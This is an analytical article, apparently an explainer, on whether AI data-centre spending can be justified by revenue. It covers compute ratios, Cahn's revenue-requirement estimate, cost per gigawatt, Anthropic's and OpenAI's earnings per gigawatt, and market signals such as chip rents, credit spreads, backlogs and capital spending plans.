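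ROIC is not very informative for a company like Anthropic, which has so little capital apart from cash that a small change in profit moves the ratio from very high to negative. Its ROIC would be very high based on its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, but was negative based on its reported operating loss. The compute ratio is more useful because it counts rent in full.

Leasing can also add to a company's reported capital. If a company leases specific machines for more than a year, it has to record them as an asset, with a matching debt, when the lease begins. A contract for cloud services usually doesn't create an asset. Anthropic's lease of Google's chips from the financing vehicle may therefore add to its reported capital, even though Anthropic didn't buy the chips.

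Anthropic plans to buy some chips itself, which would make its accounts look more like a cloud provider's. Suppose it bought $10 billion of machines like those in the first example, which would have cost $3.5 billion a year to rent, excluding running costs. In the first year, its free cash flow would fall by $10 billion, its invested capital would rise by $10 billion, and its profit would not change. After that, $2 billion of depreciation would replace $3.5 billion of rent each year, raising its annual operating profit by $1.5 billion.

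Anthropic's compute ratio would also improve. At the third quarter's level of sales, compute expense would fall from $9.86 billion to about $9.49 billion, and the ratio would rise from 1.72 to 1.79, although the chips would do the same work. Part of that gain would arise because rent covers the owner's financing costs, whereas a company that borrows to buy chips records the interest after operating profit. If Anthropic borrowed the $10 billion at the 9% rate on its Broadcom notes, it would pay $0.9 billion of interest in the first year, more than half of the gain in a typical later year.

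Anthropic would also take over the risk that the chips lose their value early. If it had to depreciate them over three years, the yearly gain in operating profit would shrink from $1.5 billion to less than $0.2 billion. If it doubled its purchases every year, it would report the same low ROIC and negative free cash flow as the provider in the first example, even if each purchase was sound.

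## How much revenue the spending requires

Return on invested capital compares profit with money already spent. The reverse calculation estimates how much customers would have to pay to justify the spending. One version starts from chip sales and covers the whole industry. Another starts from the cost of a single data centre, which makes the result easier to compare with what a developer earns.

### Cahn's calculation

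David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital first calculated how much revenue the industry's spending requires in September 2023. In his June 2024 update, *AI's $600B Question*, he takes Nvidia's yearly revenue at its latest rate and doubles it, because chips are about half the cost of owning an AI data centre and the rest goes on buildings, energy and backup generators. He then doubles the result so that the company that rents the computing and sells a product built on it keeps a gross margin of 50%.

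| Date | Nvidia's sales, yearly rate | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026, recalculated | $430 billion | $1.72 trillion |

Cahn published the first four requirements, and the sales figures beside them are those requirements divided by four. The last row uses the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the three months to 25 October (company-stated, unaudited). Cahn's 2026 version uses Nvidia's projected fourth quarter instead. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), the company expects total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in a quarter with one extra week. If data centres keep their 93% share of sales, adjusting the forecast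 to remove the extra week gives a requirement of about $1.8 trillion.

In 2024 Cahn compared the requirement with the revenue AI might plausibly bring in. He allowed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla, a total of $70 billion. Cahn called this generous, but still found that the gap had grown from $125 billion to $500 billion in nine months. Anthropic, which was not on the list, had run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, more than Cahn had allowed for all ten companies together.

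### Testing the two doublings

Later cost estimates support the first doubling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, summarises an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein that puts AI chips at 39% of the cost of building an AI data centre, networking at 13% and ordinary processors at 3%. Nvidia sells all three, so the multiplier would be about 1.8 if it supplied everything in those categories and about 2.6 if it supplied only the AI chips. These figures cover only construction, whereas Cahn's 2024 version also included energy. Adding five years of running costs would raise a multiplier of 2 to about 2.2, based on Epoch AI's figures.

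The method also leaves out chips that Nvidia doesn't sell. Epoch AI estimates that about three-quarters of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 came from its own chips. In *AI’s $1.5T Question* (2026), Cahn expects the method's result to fall further short for this reason, and because expensive memory is raising the cost of everything around the chips.

Cahn checks the answer by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026, which also gives $1.5 trillion. The match supports the answer less than it appears to, because the two sums cover different spending. Hyperscalers bought only $48.7 billion of the $89 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to July, according to S&P Global (2026), so the second sum leaves out many of Nvidia's customers. The first sum leaves out Google's chips, and the two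 omissions happen to be of similar size.

The second doubling is harder to judge because Cahn has described it in two ways. In 2024 he assigned the 50% margin to the company renting the computing, which left the cloud provider no profit. In 2026 he split it between the provider and the AI company. If each needs its own margin, the multiplier is higher than 2. Fennick's provider keeps a third of the rent and Fennick keeps 40% of its sales, so 40 cents of each customer's dollar goes to machines and upkeep, and the multiplier is 2.5.

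Research, by contrast, makes the estimate of required revenue too high. Gross margin leaves out research, but Nvidia's sales include the chips that researchers use. If a developer spends $50 on serving and $30 on research compute, a 50% gross margin requires $100 of revenue. Doubling the whole $80 gives $160, which counts research twice, once in the computing bill and again in the margin that is supposed to pay for it. The second doubling makes more sense as a requirement that revenue be twice total compute spending, a compute ratio of 2, assuming the developer gets its computing at cost. Anthropic's ratio, based on the rent it pays, was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third.

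Cahn's total of $1.72 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases have to bring in over their lifetime, though people often compare it with one year of AI sales. If the machines last five years, that is $344 billion a year. The industry would need $1.72 trillion every year only if it kept buying at the same rate for five years, because five years of purchases would then be in service. For everything bought since ChatGPT's launch, Cahn puts the lifetime requirement at roughly $3 trillion, or $600 billion a year over five years.

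### The cost of one gigawatt

Builders describe the size of a data centre by the electricity its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The owner has to recover the $38 billion with a return on it. The fixed yearly payment that repays a sum C over n years at a yearly return r is

C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

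Recovering the investment over five years with a 10% annual return takes 26.4% of the sum each year, or $10.0 billion. In the first year, $3.8 billion of that is the return and $6.2 billion pays back the investment. With running costs, the data centre needs to bring in about $10.9 billion a year.

A developer has costs besides computing. If they take 30% of revenue, computing can take at most 70%, so the developer needs $10.9 billion ÷ 0.7, or about $15.6 billion, in annual revenue per gigawatt to break even.

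Cahn's second doubling gives almost the same answer, since twice $38 billion spread over five years is $15.2 billion a year. Of the $15.6 billion in revenue, about half repays the purchase price, 15% is the owner's return, 6% covers running costs and 30% covers the developer's other costs. A 50% margin is therefore a fair approximation of all costs beyond construction, provided the machines last five years.

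The required revenue varies considerably with the assumptions. Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the construction cost, so the table lists $25 billion for chips and other equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power supply.

| Assumptions | Yearly cost per gigawatt | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5 years, 10% cost of capital | $10.9 billion | $15.6 billion |
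| Same, but revenue starts a year late | $11.9 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Same as the first row, at 15% | $12.2 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Chips last 5 years and buildings 20, at 10% | $9.0 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Chips last 7 years and buildings 20, at 10% | $7.6 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Chips last 3 years and buildings 20, at 10% | $12.5 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Chips last 5 years and buildings 20, at 15% | $10.4 billion | $14.9 billion |

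Longer-lived buildings lower the required revenue by about a sixth. The life of the chips matters more, because cutting it from seven years to three raises the requirement by two-thirds. Epoch AI's own model gives a yearly cost of $8.5 billion, close to the fourth row. That figure includes 24% of the cost of servers and networking and 13% of the cost of buildings.

Construction cost is also uncertain. Bernstein's estimate was $35 billion per gigawatt, which lowers the first row's requirement to $14.5 billion. Nvidia's was $50 billion to $60 billion, which raises it to $20 billion to $24 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating more expensive generations of chips. Cahn also says the revenue required per gigawatt has risen sharply. Electricity matters far less. Bernstein put the bill at $1.3 billion a year, with power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Epoch AI's assumptions of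 8.34 cents and equipment running at 71% of capacity imply about $0.6 billion. The difference changes the requirement by only about $1 billion.

Developers mostly rent, and a gigawatt rented for more than $10.9 billion a year even before this year's shortage. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis that put the price of one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $3.30 an hour. At 2,090 watts per chip, a gigawatt supports about 478,000 of them, which would rent for $13.8 billion a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, which works out to a similar figure of roughly $13 billion to $14 billion for each gigawatt in use. At $13.8 billion, a developer whose other costs equal 30% of revenue needs $19.7 billion of revenue per gigawatt to break even. A gigawatt of the older H100 chips, at $1.30 an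 hour each, rented for only $7.8 billion a year.

### What developers earn per gigawatt

OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 probably covers only the computing equipment's power, but it may include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's 90% range is 1.4 to 2.3 gigawatts. OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic is weaker evidence because it describes a competitor. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

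Neither company has published its capacity for 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. The table assumes a constant percentage growth rate between the two dates and uses the capacity at the middle of each quarter. The low end of each range combines the lowest starting point with the lowest forecast, and the high end combines the highest starting point with the highest forecast.

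| | Revenue, yearly rate | Capacity (estimated) | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | $22.8 billion (press-reported) | 2.2 GW (1.7 to 2.6) | $10.5 billion (9 to 14) |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $40.0 billion (press-reported) | 3.7 GW (3.1 to 4.2) | $10.8 billion (10 to 13) |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | $18.9 billion (company-stated) | 1.7 GW (1.2 to 2.2) | $11.4 billion (9 to 16) |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $67.8 billion (company-stated) | 3.3 GW (2.7 to 3.9) | $20.6 billion (17 to 25) |

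The newsletter A Letter a Day (2026) gives OpenAI's first-quarter revenue as $5.7 billion. On these estimates, OpenAI's sales grew about as fast as its capacity in 2026, and in the third quarter they roughly equaled the cost of a gigawatt, excluding staff and marketing. Even the top of its range is below $15.6 billion.

Anthropic passed that threshold, but with less room than the table suggests. Its expenses other than compute took 45% of revenue in the third quarter. At that share, it needs $19.9 billion of revenue to cover a gigawatt costing $10.9 billion, which is close to what it earned per gigawatt and consistent with its small operating loss. The capacity figure may also exclude the machines on which Amazon and Google sell Claude through their own clouds. Epoch AI estimated in May that these would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's computing capacity. Including them would lower its revenue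 to about $16.5 billion per gigawatt.

Anthropic's accounts provide a check on the third-quarter estimates. Its annualized compute expense was $39.5 billion, or about $12 billion per gigawatt, which is between the calculated cost of $10.9 billion and the surveyed rent of $13.8 billion. If its capacity were only 2 gigawatts, it would have paid nearly $20 billion per gigawatt, which is hard to believe even with expensive short-term capacity.

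### Who uses the world's AI computing

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate revenue of about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026. That is far below the $600 billion a year implied by Cahn's total, but the $600 billion covers all the machines the industry has bought, and the two companies use a minority of them.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI computing in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The table gives its estimates for the five developers with the most computing, in millions of H100 equivalents.

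| Developer | Computing, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | – | 4% |

The total is also uncertain, because the 16 million figure is based on chips entering service three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and every share rises by a third. The five developers together would then have had between 38% and 51% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably less than half.

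The rest has many uses. About half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, whose customers include companies that rent chips for their own models and companies that use Google's Gemini models. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Outside analysts estimated that 50% to 60% of Meta's AI chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology and robotics also use computing.

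Much of this use earns money that no company reports as AI revenue. Roughly half of Meta's working AI chips would draw about 0.9 gigawatts and cost about $10 billion a year at the rate calculated above. Meta sells more than $200 billion of advertising a year, so an increase of about 5% from better recommendations would cover that cost. Meta credits its recommendation systems with much of its growth, but outsiders can't measure how much of its advertising revenue depends on them.

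It is fairer to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to only their share of the requirement. Epoch AI puts their combined share of the world's AI computing at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. It expected their computing to grow about fourfold in 2026 while the world's grew about threefold, which would raise their share to between 20% and 27%. That share of Cahn's $600 billion a year is $120 billion to $160 billion, and their $131 billion falls within that range. The remaining $440 billion to $480 billion would have to come from advertising, search, cloud customers and smaller AI companies, and no published accounts show whether it does.

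This allowance for other users will shrink if the two companies keep growing faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. By then, total spending and frontier developers' revenue would be much more comparable.

### Counting the same dollar more than once

Adding up every company's AI revenue can overstate sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an app built on Fennick's model. The table shows where the money goes, using the same split between Fennick, its cloud provider and the chip maker as in the earlier example.

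| Company | Revenue | Passed to the next company | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Fennick | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | $12.50 | $17.50 |
| Chip maker | $12.50 | – | $12.50 |
| Total | $192.50 | | $100 |

The four companies report $192.50 of revenue, but the customer spent only $100. Because the provider pays the chip maker first, the same spending can also appear in different years' accounts.

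Research spending widens the gap. Fennick's research compute adds $35 to the provider's revenue, but Fennick has only $20 left after paying for serving, so its investors must cover at least $15 of the research bill. Those investors may include the provider. Cloud revenue can therefore grow without matching growth in what customers pay.

Nvidia's annual filing describes one such chain, in which "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that the company is very likely OpenAI. Money from a ChatGPT subscription can then count as revenue at OpenAI, at Microsoft or Oracle, and at Nvidia. Adding Google Cloud's sales to Anthropic's similarly double-counts the rent Anthropic pays Google.

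Counting only developers' revenue has the opposite fault, because it now misses what customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models.

The required revenue also depends on whose sales are counted. In the example, $20 of the customer's $100 pays for machines and upkeep. The requirement is 2.5 times that cost in Fennick's sales, or five times in the app maker's. Comparing app makers' sales with the $15.6 billion per gigawatt calculated for developers would make the spending look easier to justify than it is, because the developer receives only half of that money.

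## Which market signals would show the gap closing

Developers' accounts come out weeks after a quarter ends, while chip rents, interest rates on data-centre loans and companies' spending plans change sooner. None of these signals directly measures the gap between AI spending and AI revenue, and several mean opposite things for a developer that rents chips and the company that owns them.

### Chip rental prices

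A chip's owner earns its hourly rent, and a developer without a long contract pays it. For the owner, the gap is closing if rents stay above the cost of owning the chip while supply grows. A developer gains from falling rents as long as its own prices don't fall as fast.

| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour, early September 2026 | Rent per hour, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (on sale since 2022) | $3.28 | $3.11 |
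| H200 (an H100 with more memory) | $4.56 | $6.53 |
| B200 (Blackwell, the next generation) | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| B300 (a later Blackwell chip) | – | $10.85 |

The September prices come from Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November prices come from several indexes, so the small drop for the H100 may only reflect the difference in sources. The rise of about 40% for the H200 and B200 is too large for that difference to explain.

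These rents are far above the cost of ownership. The earlier estimate of $10.9 billion a year for a one-gigawatt data centre, spread over 478,000 GB200 chips running all year, is about $2.60 an hour per chip. If the site cost $60 billion, the top of Nvidia's range, the owner would need about $4.00. The B200 is from the same generation, so its rent could more than halve and still cover the cost. But the owner needs to average the break-even rent over five years, and few chips rent for as much in their fifth year as in their first.

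Some AI chip rents fell in November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate, which would bring in about $2.2 billion a year. On Ornn's index of actual deals, the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October and the H200 16% since early November. But rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

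The cause of a fall in chip rental rates matters as much as its size, because extra supply lowers rents for every developer and hurts only the chips' owners, while weak demand hurts both. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", and some of that supply has little to do with AI customers. New US rules that keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia will probably send more of those chips to the United States. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

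Some evidence also points to weak demand. Brokers say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they signed for and don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The claim is second-hand and concerns smaller companies, but such reports would come early in a glut, before any server owner reported lower revenue.

GPU rental prices change within weeks, so they are one of the earliest signals, but the indexes disagree. In mid-October, H100 deals averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Both measures leave out most of the market because large developers rent mainly under long contracts. Anthropic's estimated $12 billion per gigawatt in the third quarter would be about $2.90 an hour if all its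 chips were GB200s, less than a third of the late-November hourly price of a B200.

Rents for older chips are also evidence of how long chips stay useful, which the largest owners assume is five to six years. The H100's rent rose nearly 60% in a year, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). CoreWeave's chief executive said that prices for its A100 and H100 families rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. Rising rent for a four-year-old chip is evidence against Burry's claim that such chips lose their value in two or three years. But a shortage would also raise rents, and the H100 still rents for less than it did in September 2024.

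Ornn gives a reason why older chips might hold their value after the shortage ends. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), it compared 11 open-weight models with 8 closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Anyone can run such a model on rented older chips. If Ornn is right, the demand for open-weight models that supports the value of an H100 also takes customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

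### Contracted future revenue

A company's backlog is revenue that customers have signed for but the company has not yet earned. It changes a year or more before sales do. The best sign that the gap is closing would be a backlog that grows faster than sales and comes from many customers.

Microsoft's backlog from business customers reached $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% from a year earlier, according to company figures reported by 刘. Azure's revenue grew 48%, so the backlog is growing faster than sales. Microsoft expects Azure's revenue to grow 49% to 50% in the next quarter.

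OpenAI, which loses money, may account for a large part of that backlog. It has promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, which would make up 37% of the backlog if Microsoft had yet to earn any of it. Oracle depends more heavily on OpenAI. Rod Dubitsky, a critic of Oracle's credit rating, estimates in *AI Patient Zero* (2026) that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, or roughly $300 billion, depends on OpenAI.

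A cloud provider's backlog with a developer is also that developer's purchase commitment, so both grow when the two sign a contract, even if none of the developer's customers has committed to buy anything. The developers' own backlogs are a better measure of demand. Anthropic's $13.8 billion of contracted revenue would cover only a fifth of what it has to pay suppliers in the year to September 2027, even if all of it arrived in time.

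Anthropic's backlog also grew more slowly than its revenue in the third quarter, by 28% compared with 47%, and fell from 0.93 of a quarter's revenue to 0.81. Most of its customers pay by use, so this isn't a sign of weak demand. The multi-year contracts with minimum payments that Anthropic now offers would show up in the backlog before they showed up in revenue.

Customers can also renegotiate a contract they can't afford. A $300 billion backlog from a company that expects to burn $45 billion in a year is worth less than the same backlog from a bank or a government, but backlog totals don't separate customers by their ability to pay.

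### Borrowing costs and credit insurance

Lenders to data-centre owners can lose money if tenants do not pay. Falling interest rates on these loans would suggest that lenders think the gap is closing, provided nobody else guarantees the debt.

Oracle is the most closely watched borrower because it has spent so heavily on capacity for OpenAI. Investors can insure its debt with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults. Traders quote the yearly cost in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 385 basis points means $3.85 a year for each $100 insured. A rough chance of default follows from that price:

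yearly chance of default ≈ yearly cost of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

The table assumes the usual loss of 60%.

| Date | Cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under 60 | Under 5% |
| July 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| 12 November 2026 | About 300 | 23% |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | 28% |

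The July figure comes from 赵, in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, the two November figures from Dubitsky, and the December record from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The true chance of default is probably lower than the price implies, since insurance sellers charge extra for bearing the risk. Even so, the cost rose more than sixfold in about a year, and the latest jump followed reports that OpenAI would miss its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. The price is therefore a better signal of OpenAI's prospects than of AI demand as a whole.

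CoreWeave's borrowing costs have risen too. Its bonds yielded 9.675% when it sold them in June and about 15% in mid-October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). The yield on its 2032 bond had passed 16% by 6 November (Owen, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, 2026). At that yield, a bond that pays 9.625% a year trades at about 77 cents on the dollar.

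Some of that rise has other causes. The average yield on bonds from companies with low credit ratings was 8.41% in mid-October, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Owen also cites the broadcaster CNBC, which linked the higher costs to new political obstacles to building data centres. When a site can't get a permit, its lender is worse off, but rents may stay high for sites that already have one.

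Borrowing costs can reverse quickly, so a fall in them does not prove that the gap is closing. In June 2026 Applied Digital, which builds data centres, sold $1.59 billion of low-rated bonds for a CoreWeave site at 7%, down from 10% in November 2025 (Stan, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, 2026). About four months later, CoreWeave's own yields passed 15%.

The rate also depends on whose promise backs the loan. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in late November banks were preparing a loan to CoreWeave at about 7%, because a contract with Meta backed it. CoreWeave's bondholders had demanded 16% earlier that month. The nine-point difference mostly reflects how much more lenders trust Meta, and is weak evidence about demand for computing.

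Nvidia supports borrowers on a larger scale. *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by its July quarter the company had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments for new data centres. These include promises to pay landlords if tenants default and promises to buy capacity. A builder with such a guarantee can borrow cheaply before it has a paying customer. If demand fell, Nvidia would lose chip sales and have to pay on its guarantees at about the same time.

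Loans without a strong tenant or guarantor are therefore the most informative, but they are rare. SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that most banks still know little about the market for AI computing and insist on a highly rated tenant or guarantor. It argued that lending would stop once the hyperscalers could not guarantee any more projects.

One CoreWeave loan comes closer to testing whether lenders expect demand to last. The $2.6 billion loan, arranged in August, runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). If CoreWeave repaid it evenly, about $1 billion would fall due after the contracts ended, and lenders would depend on someone renting used chips. More loans like this at falling interest rates would be good evidence that lenders expect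 lasting demand. CoreWeave's chief executive says its multi-year contracts outlast the period over which it depreciates its chips, but that can't be true of the contracts behind this loan unless CoreWeave depreciates those chips in under three years.

### Write-downs of chips

A write-down lowers the recorded value of an asset that no longer looks able to earn back its cost. Large write-downs would mean owners had bought too much or their chips had aged faster than expected. Small write-downs are weak evidence, because accounting rules let owners delay recording a loss.

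Under US rules, a company first compares an asset's recorded value with the total cash it still expects from the asset, without discounting for time. It writes the asset down to its market value only if the expected cash is lower. In the earlier example, the machines cost $100, last five years and were expected to bring in $35 a year. After two years, their recorded value is $60.

| Cash expected in each of the last three years | Total | Write-down? |
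|---|---|---|
| $35 | $105 | No |
| $22 | $66 | No |
| $19 | $57 | Yes |

Income has to fall by more than 40% before the owner reports a loss. At $22 a year, the investment is already poor, but the accounts still value it at $60. At $19 a year, a buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay about $47, so the owner would record a loss of $13. Owners can delay the loss further by testing old and new machines for impairment as a single group, if the machines depend on one another for their income.

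A write-down also makes later years look better. Without one, the machines would lose $1 a year, with $19 of cash against $20 of depreciation. After the write-down, depreciation falls to just under $16, and the same cash produces a profit of about $3. An analyst could mistake the resulting rise in return on invested capital the following year for a recovery.

Liu's review of the third-quarter results mentions write-downs only as a possibility if new hardware arrives faster than expected. Companies usually shorten the assumed life of their hardware first, as Amazon did for some servers in 2025. This is a milder way of acknowledging that the hardware is losing value faster than planned. Both changes would come a year or more after rents fall.

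### Next year's spending plans

Hyperscalers tell investors how much they expect to spend on equipment and buildings, and revise the figure every quarter. Fitzgerald collected their spending plans for 2026.

| Planned capital spending for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
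| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimated) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Owners who raise their spending plans expect more demand, but the extra spending widens the gap until that demand arrives. The gap would be closing if spending grew more slowly than the cloud revenue it supports. In the third quarter, the four companies' spending grew faster than revenue at AWS and Azure, but not faster than revenue at Google Cloud.

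Forecasts for 2027 differ on whether that will change. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald forecasts $1 trillion, about 37% more than in 2026, which would be a much slower rise than this year's. 刘 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, nearly 80% more than in 2026, although that figure may cover more companies. With growth of 37%, return on invested capital would probably rise even if the machines earned no more than they do now, because a smaller share of them would be new.

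Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, slightly faster than in the third quarter, which gives investors a figure to check its plans against. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, and says they will become profitable once the products built on them have enough revenue.

A cut in spending would be a serious warning if it came from weak orders. The only cut in October was due to suppliers' late deliveries, not weak orders. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, and some of that spending will move into 2027. Owners may also keep spending after demand weakens, because each fears losing customers to the others and they have already signed many of the purchase contracts.

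### Share prices

Share prices react to news within minutes, but the reaction depends on how the news compares with what investors expected. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, even though Google Cloud's revenue had doubled. Free cash flow had turned negative, but advertising revenue had also missed forecasts and net profit had fallen about 25%, mainly because Alphabet's investments in other companies lost value. The share price alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the fall.

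Amazon's shares fell nearly 7% in late trading after its results, while investors welcomed Microsoft's. This suggests that investors had begun to care more about cash than growth. But they were partly rewarding Microsoft for a delay, because late deliveries had contributed to its cash flow.

By late November, Nvidia's shares had fallen by nearly half from their October peak, a loss of more than $2.7 trillion, including a 14% drop on 20 November. H100 rents were still nearly 60% higher than a year earlier. One of the two markets may turn out to be wrong about demand, but the prices also cover different periods. A rent reflects what a chip can earn this month, while Nvidia's value depends on sales over many years.

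Some share price movements have little to do with computing. On 24 November Nvidia's shares lost nearly 6% as a rally over the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faded. Anthropic's shares closed below their offer price the same day but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Forlini, and Anthropic's customers can't have changed their spending that much in ten days.

The news about OpenAI's sales in early December had a clearer link to the gap. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, as one would expect if a large tenant's revenue fell short, and its bonds and credit insurance moved the same way. Because all three prices responded to the same report, they count as only one piece of evidence.

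### Two cases where one signal misleads

Developers' bids for chips raise the rent index equally whether customers or investors fund them, but only bids funded by customers close the gap. At $9.52 an hour, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would rent for about $40 billion a year. If a third of Anthropic's capacity served customers in the third quarter, each gigawatt used that way brought in about $62 billion a year. A developer earning that much could rent extra capacity at the $40 billion rate and still make a gross profit. Another developer might pay the same amount from its last funding round to train a model that has no customers yet.

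Chip rents can even rise because lenders have become more cautious. According to Sing Tao Daily, the website ZeroHedge suggests that banks now lend less against chips, so companies that would have bought them have to rent. In that case, higher rents would be a sign of financial strain.

Comparing rents with customers' spending helps to separate these cases. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that rents rose in November, while paid token use rose 79% and the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% in October. One month is weak evidence, and price cuts often take time to attract new use. If spending kept growing slowly while rents stayed high, investors would probably be paying for much of the computing.

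A rising compute ratio is just as ambiguous, because either higher sales or lower research compute can cause it. The table compares a year in which Fennick's sales grow by half with one in which it cuts research compute by a third.

| $ million | Starting point | Sales grow by half | Research compute falls by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Inference | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Research compute | 70 | 70 | 47 |
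| Compute ratio | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Operating loss | 60 | 40 | 37 |

The last two columns have the same ratio and gross margin, and the operating loss is slightly smaller in the one where Fennick sold nothing extra. But cutting research may leave the company with a weaker model a year later. To tell the two cases apart, an investor needs to know revenue growth and, ideally, how much compute went to research.

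### The signals together

Early signals in this table can move before the quarterly accounts show a change in demand, and late ones move with the accounts or after them.

| Signal | Timing | Mainly concerns | Gap closing if | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Early | Owner | They stay above cost as supply grows | B200 at $9.52 an hour (index) |
| Credit costs | Early | Owner | They fall without guarantees | Oracle at a record 385 basis points (market price) |
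| Spending plans | Early | Owner | They grow more slowly than cloud revenue | $720–740 billion for 2026 (company-stated) |
| Cloud backlog | Early | Owner | It grows and spreads across customers | Microsoft: $677 billion, up 73% (company-stated) |
| Developer backlog | Early | Developer | It grows faster than sales | Anthropic: $13.8 billion, up 28% in a quarter (company-stated) |
| Price against volume | Early | Developer | Volume grows faster than prices fall | Spending up 8% in November (press-reported) |
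| Share prices | Early | Both | Other signals agree | Oracle down 7.8% on 4 December |
| Compute ratio | Late | Developer | It rises without research cuts | Anthropic: 1.72, down from 2.08 (company-stated) |
| Gross margin | Late | Developer | It rises as prices fall | OpenAI: 43% in 2025 (audited) |
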